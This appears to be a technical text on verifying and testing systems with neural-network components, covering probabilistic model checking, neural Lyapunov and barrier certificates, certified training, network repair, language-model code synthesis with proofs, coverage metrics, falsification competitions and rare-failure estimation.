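A Markov chain can represent the sun with separate "dazzled" and "clear" versions of each state, but engineers must then know how often the sun is low. If they don't, they can use a Markov decision process, in which some moves are choices rather than random events. The controller may make these choices, or they may represent events in the environment whose probability is unknown. If we treat whether the sun is low as such a choice, the collision probability can be anywhere from 0.01³, or one in a million, to 0.91³, or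 about 75 per cent.

Probabilistic model checkers such as PRISM and Storm automate these calculations. The user describes the states and moves, and writes a requirement in temporal logic, such as "the car never collides". For a Markov chain, the program solves equations like those above to compute the probability that the requirement holds. For a decision process, it computes the highest and lowest probabilities over all ways of making the choices. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) notes that these tools have handled chains with billions of states.

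### Modelling the errors of a camera network

Engineers can include a camera and its neural network in a Markov model by replacing them with a table of error probabilities. The table comes from a confusion matrix, which records how often the network gives each answer for each true situation in a test set. Mangal notes in *Research Statement* that the table's size depends on the number of possible answers, not the number of parameters in the network. A network with a billion parameters that answers only "obstacle" or "clear" therefore adds very little to the model's size. A later section covers such a model for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi.

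The numbers in the table are estimates, so an exact calculation with them is not a guarantee about the real system. Mangal uses confidence intervals instead of single values to allow for sampling error. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) also assumes that no distribution shift occurs.

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate table for each scenario. At each time step, its PRISM model draws the network's output at random from the current scenario's table. If low sun and clear conditions were separate scenarios, such a model would capture the dependence in the car example. But within a scenario, errors at different time steps are still independent given the true state, so the model would underestimate the risk from a detector that repeatedly misses one unusual obstacle in good light.

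### Certificates for noisy systems

Finite-state Markov chains suit systems that move between distinct situations. Position and speed vary continuously, and dividing them into cells can produce too many states. A supermartingale certificate avoids this division by using a single function to bound the failure probability.

The function B assigns a number to every state x and must satisfy three conditions:

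1. B(x) is never negative.
2. B does not increase on average from one step to the next, whatever the current state.
3. B(x) is at least c in every unsafe state, where c is a positive number.

The values of B along a run then form a supermartingale, a random sequence whose expected next value is never more than its current value. Ville's inequality, which *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) applies to systems controlled by neural networks, states that

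P(B ever reaches c) ≤ B(x₀)/c

where x₀ is the starting state. To see why, imagine stopping each run as soon as B reaches c. The average value of B when the runs stop cannot be more than B(x₀). Runs that reached c contribute at least c to this average and the others contribute at least 0, so the share of runs that reached c is at most B(x₀)/c.

For example, suppose a vehicle is 1 metre off course, and each second its error either halves or grows by half, with equal probability. The average factor is (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1, so B(x) = x satisfies the conditions. If an error of 10 metres is unsafe, the vehicle has at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching it. The function √x also satisfies the conditions but gives a weaker bound of 32 per cent.

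The result also depends on the noise model. If the error can grow by 60 per cent instead of 50, B(x) = x increases on average and is no longer a certificate. The function x^0.67 is still a certificate, but its bound is about 21 per cent.

Many systems have noise that never dies down, and given enough time they may leave any safe region. Engineers can then allow B to increase by up to β per step on average, which bounds the probability of failure within K steps by

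(B(x₀) + βK)/c

This bound weakens as K grows, and it can be very loose. Suppose a controller halves a car's sideways error at each step, and wind adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. With B(x) = x², B increases by at most 0.01 per step on average. If the car starts in the centre and an error of 3 metres is unsafe, the bound for 100 steps is 1/9, or about 11 per cent. The true probability is practically zero, since the error rarely exceeds a few tenths of a metre.

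The best possible certificate B is the true failure probability as a function of the starting state. Simple formulas may fit this function poorly, so researchers use neural networks for B. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen and Calvert, 2022) does this because earlier methods mostly searched small classes of functions, such as low-degree polynomials. It uses bound propagation to check that the network satisfies the conditions for a certificate, and bounds the probability that the system stays safe for a limited time.

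*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) gives an example with two networks. One is a controller for balancing an inverted pendulum under random disturbances, and the other is the certificate. The certificate gives a lower bound on the probability that the pendulum avoids the unsafe states, reaches a target region and stays there. A program trains the certificate on sampled states, as the next section explains. Samples cannot show that the certificate's conditions hold everywhere, so a separate check uses interval bounds to cover the states between them.

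## Synthesis of controllers, certificates and provable networks

Synthesis constructs something from its specification, whereas most of the methods so far check an already trained network against one. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to work on digital circuits in 1963. Researchers later extended it to ordinary programs and, by 2009, to robot controllers.

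Those methods produce programs that are correct by construction. Training a network gives no such assurance, because it only improves the network's behaviour on sampled inputs. Researchers therefore combine training with verification and use the verifier's findings to guide further training.

### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis uses two programs, a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a candidate that works on all the examples collected so far, and the verifier searches for a counterexample. If the verifier finds one, the learner adds it to the examples and proposes a new candidate. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, or when time runs out.

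Suppose a vehicle is x metres off course, and its error grows by a fifth at each step unless a controller corrects it. The next error is

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

where the command u must lie in [−0.5, 0.5]. We want a controller that always reduces |x|.

1. The learner proposes u = −0.1x. The verifier returns x = 1, which moves to 1.1.
2. The learner adds this example and proposes u = −0.7x, cut off at the limits. Now x = 1 moves to 0.7, but the verifier returns x = 3. The limit reduces the command from −2.1 to −0.5, so the error grows to 3.1.
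3. No retraining can fix this, because −0.5 is already the strongest correction available. The same is true whenever |x| is 2.5 or more, so the learner keeps the controller and restricts the claim to |x| below 2.5.

The verifier can now complete the proof. If |x| is at most about 0.71, the command stays within its limits and the error halves. For larger errors, the new size is 1.2|x| − 0.5, which is smaller than |x| when |x| is below 2.5.

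This controller is also a small network, since

u = ReLU(0.5 − 0.7x) − ReLU(−0.7x − 0.5) − 0.5

Teuber and colleagues used a similar loop to retrain their cruise controller in regions where it had failed. The loop may never finish for a large network, because training on a new counterexample can make the network wrong in states where it used to be correct.

### Lyapunov and barrier functions

A certificate function assigns a number to every state, and its properties, once checked, prove that the system is stable or stays safe. The function V(x) = |x| in the example is a Lyapunov function, which proves that a system settles at a target state. If the target is 0, the conditions are

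V(0) = 0
V(x) > 0 for every other x in the region
V(x⁺) < V(x) for every other x in the region

For a continuous-time system x′ = f(x), the last condition becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, which means that V always decreases along the system's path.

These conditions alone do not stop the system from leaving the region where they hold. Tools therefore look for a number c such that all states with V(x) ≤ c lie inside the region. A system that starts in this smaller set can't leave it, because V never rises. The set is a proved region of attraction.

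A barrier function proves only that a system stays safe, wherever it ends up. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give these conditions for continuous motion:

B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state
B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state
∇B(x)·f(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 wherever B(x) ≥ 0

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary, where B is zero, the last condition prevents B from falling, so the system cannot cross into the unsafe states. Further inside, B may fall, but only at a limited rate.

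For a system that moves in steps, it is enough that B(x⁺) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0. In the example, B(x) = 2.4 − |x| meets this condition, because a vehicle 2.4 metres off course moves to 2.38. (The supermartingales of the previous section do a similar job for random systems, with the sign reversed.)

As with supermartingales, V or B can be a neural network, and researchers often train it together with the controller. Training penalises violations of the conditions at sampled states, and a verifier then checks them across the whole region. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses architectures that guarantee V is positive away from the target, so the verifier has fewer conditions to check.

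Very close to the target, V and its rate of decrease both approach zero, so even a tiny numerical error in the bounds can make the proof fail. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) treats states in this region separately for a controller that levitates an iron ball. It uses a linear approximation to establish stability near the target and dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear formulas, to check the Lyapunov conditions over a wider region.

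If outside forces keep disturbing the system, it may never settle exactly at the target. Suppose wind can push the vehicle up to 0.05 metres at each step. Near the target, the new error can be as large as 0.5|x| + 0.05, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is above 0.1. For large errors, the limit of 2.5 metres drops to 2.25. The claim is now that a vehicle starting less than 2.25 metres from its course eventually stays within about 0.1 metres of it. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) proves claims of this kind.

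### What neural certificates have proved

A network trained on individual counterexamples can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions at those states and still be hard to verify. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes training on boxes of states instead. Bound propagation gives an upper bound on the violation of the Lyapunov condition anywhere in a box, and training reduces that bound. The program splits boxes that still fail, and alpha-beta-CROWN can start the final verification from the same boxes.

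The table compares this method with an earlier one by Yang and colleagues that trains on counterexamples. The last column gives the share of the states under consideration that lie in the proved region of attraction, calculated from the published volumes.

| System | State dimensions | Verification time, training on counterexamples | Verification time, training on boxes | Proved region compared with the earlier method | Share of states proved |
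|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s | 1.8 s | 2.1 times as large | 88% |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 39 s | 3.0 s | 1.1 times | 58% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | No model available | 2.7 s | – | 8% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 h | 49 s | 16.5 times | 1% |
| Quadrotor, controlled from sensor outputs | 8 | 8.9 h | 0.8 h | 164 times | 0.1% |

Verification of the largest system did not finish in 12 hours without the reused boxes. Training on boxes often takes longer than training on counterexamples, but the total time for the largest system was still lower.

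The shares in the last column fall partly because of geometry. A circle that touches all four sides of a square fills 79 per cent of it, but the corresponding ball in eight dimensions fills only 1.6 per cent of its box. Even so, a proof that covers a thousandth of the states is useful only if the system normally starts in one of those states.

Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern. For a pendulum with two state dimensions, verification took about a second and the proved region covered 72 to 75 per cent of the states, depending on the network's depth. The region for a classical controller designed from a linear approximation covered 23 per cent. For a cart-pole with four dimensions, the corresponding figures were about 5.4 and 0.2 per cent. Verification took about eight minutes for a quadrotor with six dimensions and nine and a half hours for a robot arm with eight. Their verifier also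 reports success once its upper and lower bounds on the worst case are within a set tolerance of each other, so a condition it accepts could in principle be violated by up to that tolerance.

Linear bounds have also made barrier functions faster to check. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) verified six of them in between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes each. dReal could verify only two of the six, taking more than 10 minutes on one and more than 30 on the other, where the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. The hardest function required examining about three million regions.

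As with the earlier methods that divide up the input space, the main obstacle is the number of dimensions. A running system visits only a tiny part of the state space, so Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the certificate during operation, and only for states the system could soon reach.

The 2026 verification competition included two benchmarks of this type. One used a quadrotor controller and Lyapunov function trained by Shi and colleagues' method. Ladner and colleagues report that alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 cases, proving 68 and refuting 12, while no other tool proved any. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's physics with a small ReLU network trained to approximate it, so the proofs apply to the approximation. A claim about the quadrotor would also need a bound on the approximation error.

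The other benchmark, cersyve, contains safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state dimensions. Each task has one certificate from initial training and another from later fine-tuning. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. We would expect this split if fine-tuning had repaired every certificate, but the published totals do not show which six were proved.

The same approach works outside robotics. *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis* (2026) applies it to models of a spreading virus, including one in which infection persists at a steady level without a controller.

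### Training classifiers to be provable

Certified training applies the same idea to classifiers. Ordinary training minimises a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on each training image. For local robustness, we would prefer to minimise the worst loss within the permitted radius ε:

max of loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where y is the correct label. Computing this maximum exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the worst input that an attack can find, which may underestimate the maximum. Certified training uses an upper bound from a method such as interval analysis.

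Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points on a training image. An attack reduces the lead to 1, and interval analysis can only show that it stays above −1. Adversarial training would treat the network as correct on this image, but certified training penalises it for the possible lead of −1. Training can reduce this penalty by making the network either more robust or easier to bound. Certified training therefore makes later proofs easier but leaves the network less freedom to fit the data.

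The competition's certified-training benchmark uses the six image classifiers mentioned earlier, which Kaulen trained with a mixture of the adversarial and interval losses. The table gives their standard accuracy (on unaltered test images) and their certified accuracy, measured with alpha-beta-CROWN, in per cent.

| Images and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
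| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 83.54 | 66.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41.21 | 27.81 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 |

Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 routinely gives more than 90 per cent accuracy, so certified training lowers accuracy by several percentage points at the smaller radius and by more than 30 at the larger one, even though the larger radius is only about 3 per cent of the brightness range. Few engineers would accept a detector that misclassifies over 40 per cent of clear images to get robustness proofs for about 35 per cent of them.

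Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. At radius 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy than the normal one, but the verifier timed out on 14.3 per cent of its images, compared with 6.6 per cent for the normal network. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wide network would have reached 74.6 per cent and the normal one 72.6 per cent, so the wide network may be more robust. Faster verifiers might settle the question. However, the competition used 60 cases from these six networks, chosen to include many difficult ones, and the best tool settled only 38.

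Training for provability can have much smaller drawbacks for controllers. Shi and colleagues' method enlarged the proved regions and sped up verification. The navigation controller trained on sets, described earlier, was also much faster to verify.

### Replacing a network with a program

Another option is to train a network in the usual way and then copy its behaviour into something simpler, such as a decision tree or a short program. Researchers call the result a programmatic policy. We could replace the vehicle's controller with this one:

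```
if x >= 0.25:    u = -0.5
elif x <= -0.25: u = 0.5
else:            u = 0
```

It has only three cases, each linear. If |x| is between 0.25 and 2.5, the error shrinks. If |x| is below 0.25, the error grows by a fifth, to at most 0.3, and the next correction reduces it. So a vehicle that starts less than 2.5 metres off course eventually stays within 0.3 metres of it. The original controller brings the error to zero, so the performance lost is the remaining error of up to 0.3 metres.

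In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees from networks. VIPER runs the tree, records the states it reaches, and adds the network's actions in those states to the training data. Without this step, the tree would be trained only on the network's own runs and would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

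On a simplified version of Pong, an SMT solver found that the tree could miss a ball that started at the edge of the screen. The researchers corrected the tree and proved that it would never lose. On the Atari version, a tree matched the network's perfect score, but its inputs were positions and speeds that another program had extracted from the screen. A tree that worked directly from pixels would probably be too large to verify, so VIPER does not solve the problem of perception.

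In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs that imitate a network driving a simulated racing car. The programs had slower lap times than the network, but steered more smoothly and coped better with tracks they had not been trained on. Short programs are also easier to check than networks.

### Repairing a trained network

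If a network is almost right, engineers may prefer to change a few weights rather than retrain it. Provable repair looks for the smallest change that guarantees a given property.

The toy network from the first section violates the requirement that y be at most 1.9, since y can reach 2. We can write its output as

y = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂

where both weights are currently 1. Changing them does not affect when the ReLUs switch on or off, so y is still linear on each of the four triangles, and its largest value occurs at a corner. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 we have h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so w₁ must be at most 0.95. The corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 gives the same limit for w₂, and y is zero at the remaining corners. Reducing both weights to 0.95 therefore guarantees the requirement for every input.

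The repair also lowers every other positive output by 5 per cent, including those that already met the requirement. In a classifier, such side effects can cause new errors on inputs the repair did not cover.

Repairing an earlier layer is harder because changing its weights moves the boundaries between linear regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by keeping two copies of the weights. The original copy determines which units are on, and the second computes the values. If only one layer of the second copy changes, the output depends linearly on the change, and a linear program can find the smallest change that repairs the network. The method must list the corners of every linear region in the area it repairs, so it is practical for individual points, lines and planes, but not for large, high-dimensional regions.

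### Code written by language models

Synthesis can also produce the ordinary software around a network. In "vericoding", a person supplies a formal specification, a language model writes the code along with a proof or hints for one, and a proof tool checks the result. The model doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the tool rejects code it cannot prove correct. The tool must also reject shortcuts, such as commands that make it accept a statement without proof.

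*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested off-the-shelf language models on this task. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of problems in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. Dafny and Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) pass much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to write more of it. However, each language had a different set of problems, so the percentages do not isolate the effect of the language.

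The same researchers report that the success rate on an older Dafny task, adding the hints needed to verify existing programs, rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. Newer models can therefore probably do better than the 2025 results indicate.

A higher success rate would not help if the specification were wrong. Suppose we ask for a function that keeps the vehicle's command within its limits, and write this in Dafny:

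```
method Limit(u: real) returns (r: real)
  ensures -0.5 <= r <= 0.5
{
  r := 0.0;
}
```

The code meets the specification, but it always returns zero, so the vehicle would never correct its course. We could add that r must equal u whenever u is within the limits. The specification would still allow the function to return −0.5 when u is 3, which would steer the vehicle the wrong way. A complete specification must also state that r is 0.5 when u is above 0.5, and −0.5 when u is below −0.5.

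Automated synthesis makes such gaps more dangerous, because the program searches for anything that passes the check, and a useless solution is often the easiest to find. Shi and colleagues added a penalty for small regions of attraction when they trained their controllers, because training could otherwise satisfy the Lyapunov condition by shrinking the region to almost nothing.

Engineers can look for gaps in a specification by testing it on outputs they know to be wrong. For Limit, they could check whether the specification rejects a result of 0 when u is 3. The version in the code above would not reject it.

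## Testing and simulation

The function Limit is easy to check on a single input, because anyone can work out that the right command for u = 3 is 0.5. Testers of a learned component rarely know the right output. A program can generate a million new road pictures, but someone would have to label each one before testers could tell which of the network's answers were wrong. Software engineers call a way of telling right outputs from wrong ones a test oracle, and a network usually has none outside the labelled data.

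### Testing without known answers

Testers can get around this by comparing networks. If two networks trained for the same task disagree about a picture, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody has to label the picture to find that out. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced a tool that searches for such pictures. Suppose two networks both classify a picture x as a car. In simplified form, the tool changes the picture to increase

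f₁(x) − λ f₂(x) + μ n(x)

where f₁ and f₂ are the two networks' scores for "car", n is the output of a unit that no test has activated yet, and λ and μ set the balance between the three terms. The method is gradient ascent, applied to the picture instead of the weights. Users can restrict the changes to realistic ones, such as different lighting.

DeepXplore compares networks trained for the same task and searches for inputs on which they disagree. In one example, a steering network correctly turned left on one picture but turned right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Across 15 networks, the tool found an average of one failing input per second on a laptop. However, a disagreement does not show which network is wrong, and the comparison cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make, as they may if they learned from similar data.

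Metamorphic testing needs only one network. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change when the input changes in a known way. For example, darkening a picture should hardly change the steering angle. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two tools that use such relations. DeepTest applies changes such as shifts and rotations to road pictures, and DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow.

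The toy network has a relation of this kind, because changing the sign of x₂ only swaps its two units. The inputs (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, −0.3) must give the same output, and both give 1.2. This test would expose a fault that changed the weight of one unit, but not a fault that added 5 to every output, because both results would then be 6.2.

The relation itself can also be wrong. Mirroring a road picture, for example, moves the oncoming traffic to the other side of the road, so the right steering angle may not be the opposite of the original. Monotonicity, described earlier, is also a metamorphic relation. A tester can check it for a network of any size, but only on some pairs of inputs.

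### Neuron coverage and its successors

Testers also need to know when they have tested enough. For ordinary programs they often measure code coverage, the share of the program's statements that at least one test has run. This doesn't work for networks, which run nearly the same code on every input. Pei and colleagues found that for most of their networks, one random input ran all of the code but activated less than 10 per cent of the units. They proposed measuring neuron coverage instead:

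neuron coverage = (units whose output exceeds t in at least one test) / (all units)

The tester chooses the threshold t, and the outputs are usually rescaled first to lie between 0 and 1.

Tests can achieve high coverage and still miss faults. With a threshold of zero and no rescaling, the single input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0 activates every unit of the toy network, giving 100 per cent coverage. But the output is only 1, so this test misses the violations of the requirement y ≤ 1.9.

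Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test set. They modified two standard attack programs to activate more units and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks that classify pictures or steer a car. Of 64 comparisons, 2 showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and the number of defects found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural.

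A "defect" in this study was a successful attack, a small change to an input that made the network's answer wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence about other faults, such as errors in snowy conditions, but good evidence against using neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier results were more favourable because the tools that achieved high coverage were also searching for attacks, and that search probably found the faults.

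Researchers have since proposed many other measures, and *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen. Some divide each unit's output range into sections and count how many sections the tests reach. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes surprise adequacy as based on the idea that good tests should be surprising compared with the training data. Input domain coverage uses a second network to summarise each input as a few features, then measures how many combinations of features the tests include, without using the units of the network being tested. Kim and colleagues note that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection.

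Neural Coverage (NLC), a leading measure from 2023, uses the variances and covariances of the units' outputs. Its score can fall when testers add tests. If two tests give a unit the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set exercises the unit at least as well. NLC's developers therefore ignore any test that would lower the score, but this makes the result depend on the order of the tests. In this example, the final score is 62.5 if the tests with outputs 5 and −5 come first and 100 if they come last. In experiments on real networks, the order changed the score by up to 10.42 per cent. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

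*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests based mainly on accuracy, input diversity or neural coverage provide limited evidence about the safety of the whole system. Even a perfect measure of this kind would describe only the network. Testers have to run the whole system, usually in a simulator, to get evidence about its safety.

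### Searching for a run that fails

Falsification is a search for a run that violates a specification. It uses the STL margin, which is negative when a run violates the requirement, as a guide to how close each run came to failing. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose the quantities the tester can vary, such as the weather or the actions of other cars.
2. Simulate the run and record it.
3. Compute the margin, and stop if it is negative.
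4. Use the margins so far to choose new values, and repeat.

We can follow the search with the small network from the previous section, which steers a vehicle back to its course. If the vehicle is x metres off course, its next error is

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w

where u is −0.7x, cut off at −0.5 and 0.5, and w is a gust of wind between −0.6 and 0.6 metres. The vehicle starts on course and must stay within 1 metre of it for three steps. The margin is therefore 1 minus the largest error. A search might proceed like this:

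| Run | Gusts | Errors | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, −0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, −0.15, 0.225 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.45, 0.525 | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.9, 1.18 | −0.18 |

Reversing the second gust lowered the margin, so the search kept the gusts in one direction and then made them stronger. The fourth run failed, giving a counterexample that anyone with the simulator can reproduce. If each gust were drawn uniformly at random, only one run in 640 would fail.

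The search can get stuck at values where every small change raises the margin, even though a failure exists elsewhere. Tools therefore use methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a run with a higher margin to get away from such values. The problem of scale described earlier also affects the search, because one quantity can hide another's effect on the margin. The tool ForeSee avoids this by choosing one part of the formula at a time and reducing that part's margin.

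### The 2026 falsification competition

The ARCH workshop, which runs the competition for control loops described earlier, also runs one for falsification tools. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for eight tools and for uniform random sampling. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per trial. Participants ran the tools on their own computers and submitted the inputs they believed caused violations.

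Khandait then independently checked whether each submitted input was within the permitted range, whether it violated the requirement, and whether the reported margin agreed with the verdict. The check rejected some fuel-control inputs because the throttle was exactly 61.2 degrees, which the rules excluded. The original values were slightly lower, but the file format had rounded them up.

CRLFal, one of two tools that took a new approach, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It chooses the inputs piece by piece during a run and gets a reward after each piece, based on how much the system's latest behaviour contributed to a violation. It found violations of all ten requirements for an automatic gearbox in every trial, with a limit of 100 simulations instead of 1,500, but there are no reported results for the systems with neural controllers.

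GLLMPro uses a language model, GPT-5, to suggest inputs. Its prompt contains the requirement, a description of the system's inputs and outputs, and the margins of earlier runs. A separate program discards suggestions that break the rules or repeat earlier ones, and the discarded suggestions do not count towards the 1,500 simulations.

In one benchmark, a neural network controller must hold a floating magnet at a target position that changes during the run. Whenever the magnet is outside a tolerance band around the target, it must return within two seconds and then stay inside for one second. For a target of 2, the band extends 0.065 on either side, or 0.085 in a second version. The wider band makes the requirement easier to meet, so violations are harder to find. For the fixed input format, the table gives the number of successful trials out of ten, with the average number of simulations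 in those trials in brackets.

| Tool | Narrow band | Wide band |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 10 (277) | No result listed |
| ARIsTEO | 10 (129), unconfirmed | 4 (358), unconfirmed |
| ATheNA | 10 (53), unconfirmed | 1 (305), unconfirmed |
| ForeSee | 10 (127) | 5 (809) |
| GLLMPro | 10 (158) | 10 (170) |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 (76) | 0 |

The unconfirmed results are probably correct. The same checking program rejected similar results a year earlier, but manual inspection found them correct, as Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explain in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. The participant who wrote the program had left the competition, and the others did not have time to find the bug in it.

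Random sampling always succeeded on the narrow band, so that version is a weak test of whether the tools can find rare failures. The wide band separates the tools better, and the language model did best on it. It did even better on a gearbox requirement that the car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds. GLLMPro found a violation in its first simulation in all ten trials, while random sampling never found one.

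The prompts included the signal names "throttle" and "brake", so GPT-5 could have guessed that full throttle without braking would give the highest speed. ATheNA's engineers had given it much the same hint, but it never found a violation, perhaps because its search did not get close enough to the extreme values. The gearbox benchmark is also about ten years old, so GPT-5 may have seen it during training. GPT-5's success on the magnet is therefore more impressive, although that benchmark is public too.

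Failing to find a violation is weak evidence that a system is safe. In another benchmark, a recurrent network (one that carries information from step to step) controls a steam condenser, and no tool found a violation of the system's requirement in 2026. But in 2025 a tool called FReaK, which did not take part in 2026, found one in all ten trials when it could choose the form of the input signal, using 45 simulations on average.

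Part-X, one of the algorithms in the competition, also estimates the share of inputs that cause a violation. For a gearbox requirement about second gear, it reported an upper limit of zero with 95 per cent confidence. That limit must be wrong, because Part-X found violations in all ten trials, and random sampling needed only 74 simulations on average to find one, which suggests that more than 1 per cent of inputs fail. Khandait and colleagues publish Part-X's estimates without analysing them in depth.

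### Describing a distribution of scenes

For traffic, the tester also has to describe the situations to simulate. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) uses a four-level classification of scenarios. A functional scenario describes a situation in words, such as "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing". An abstract scenario expresses the same situation formally, a logical scenario gives ranges for quantities such as the pedestrian's speed, and a concrete scenario fixes every value so that a simulator can run it.

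Scenic is a programming language for writing such descriptions. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, so running it repeatedly gives different arrangements of cars and pedestrians that all fit the description. It can also include constraints, such as requiring a car to be in a lane. VerifAI, a companion toolkit, draws scenes from the program, simulates them and computes the margin for each. It can choose scenes at random or use the margins to search for failures.

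Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, used both tools to test a car running Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses at 1 metre per second. The Scenic program drew three numbers uniformly from these ranges:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Delay before the pedestrian starts to cross | 7 to 15 seconds |
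| Distance walked before hesitating | 4 to 7 metres |
| Length of the hesitation | 1 to 3 seconds |

The requirement was that the centres of the car and the pedestrian stay more than 2.5 metres apart. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so the centre of a pedestrian directly ahead could be little more than 0.4 metres from the bumper. Of 1,294 simulated runs, 2 per cent violated the requirement, and no simple rule separated them from the safe ones, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed the violations.

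Because the scenes were random samples, the 2 per cent also estimates the failure rate in the simulator for this distribution. It cannot be used to estimate how often the car would endanger real pedestrians, because nobody had measured how often pedestrians behave in these ways.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

Suppose we have a realistic distribution and want to measure the failure rate p by plain random sampling. With n runs, the typical relative error of the estimate is

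√((1 − p)/(np))

Estimating a failure probability p with an error of 10 per cent takes about 100/p runs. A failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about 100 million runs to measure, although about 3 million runs without a failure would be enough to show that the rate is below that. For the vehicle in the wind, with uniform and independent gusts, we would need 63,900 runs.

Importance sampling reduces this number by making failures more common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Let F(x) be 1 if run x fails and 0 otherwise, let p(x) be the run's real probability, and let q(x) be its probability in the altered simulation. Then

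failure rate = Σ p(x) F(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the altered simulation. So we can draw runs from q, give each failing run the value p(x)/q(x) and each safe run the value 0, and average these values. This estimate gives the correct failure rate on average, provided that q can produce every failure that p can.

In the wind example, a run can fail only if all three gusts blow the same way and are stronger than 0.3, 0.45 and 0.42 metres respectively. We therefore choose a direction at random and draw gusts only between these values and 0.6. One run in six now fails. Such runs make up 0.9375 per cent of the original distribution, so every failure has the weight 0.009375, and the estimate is

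0.009375 × 1/6 = 0.0015625, or 1 in 640

An error of 10 per cent now takes only 500 runs, about 128 times fewer than before.

The method can also be badly wrong with no sign of it in the results. If we forgot the gusts from one side, for example, we would get a rate of 1 in 1,280. For long runs, the weight is a product of one factor per step, so if q doubled the probability of the simulated event at each of 100 steps, the weight would be 1/2¹⁰⁰. A few runs with unusually large weights could then dominate the average.

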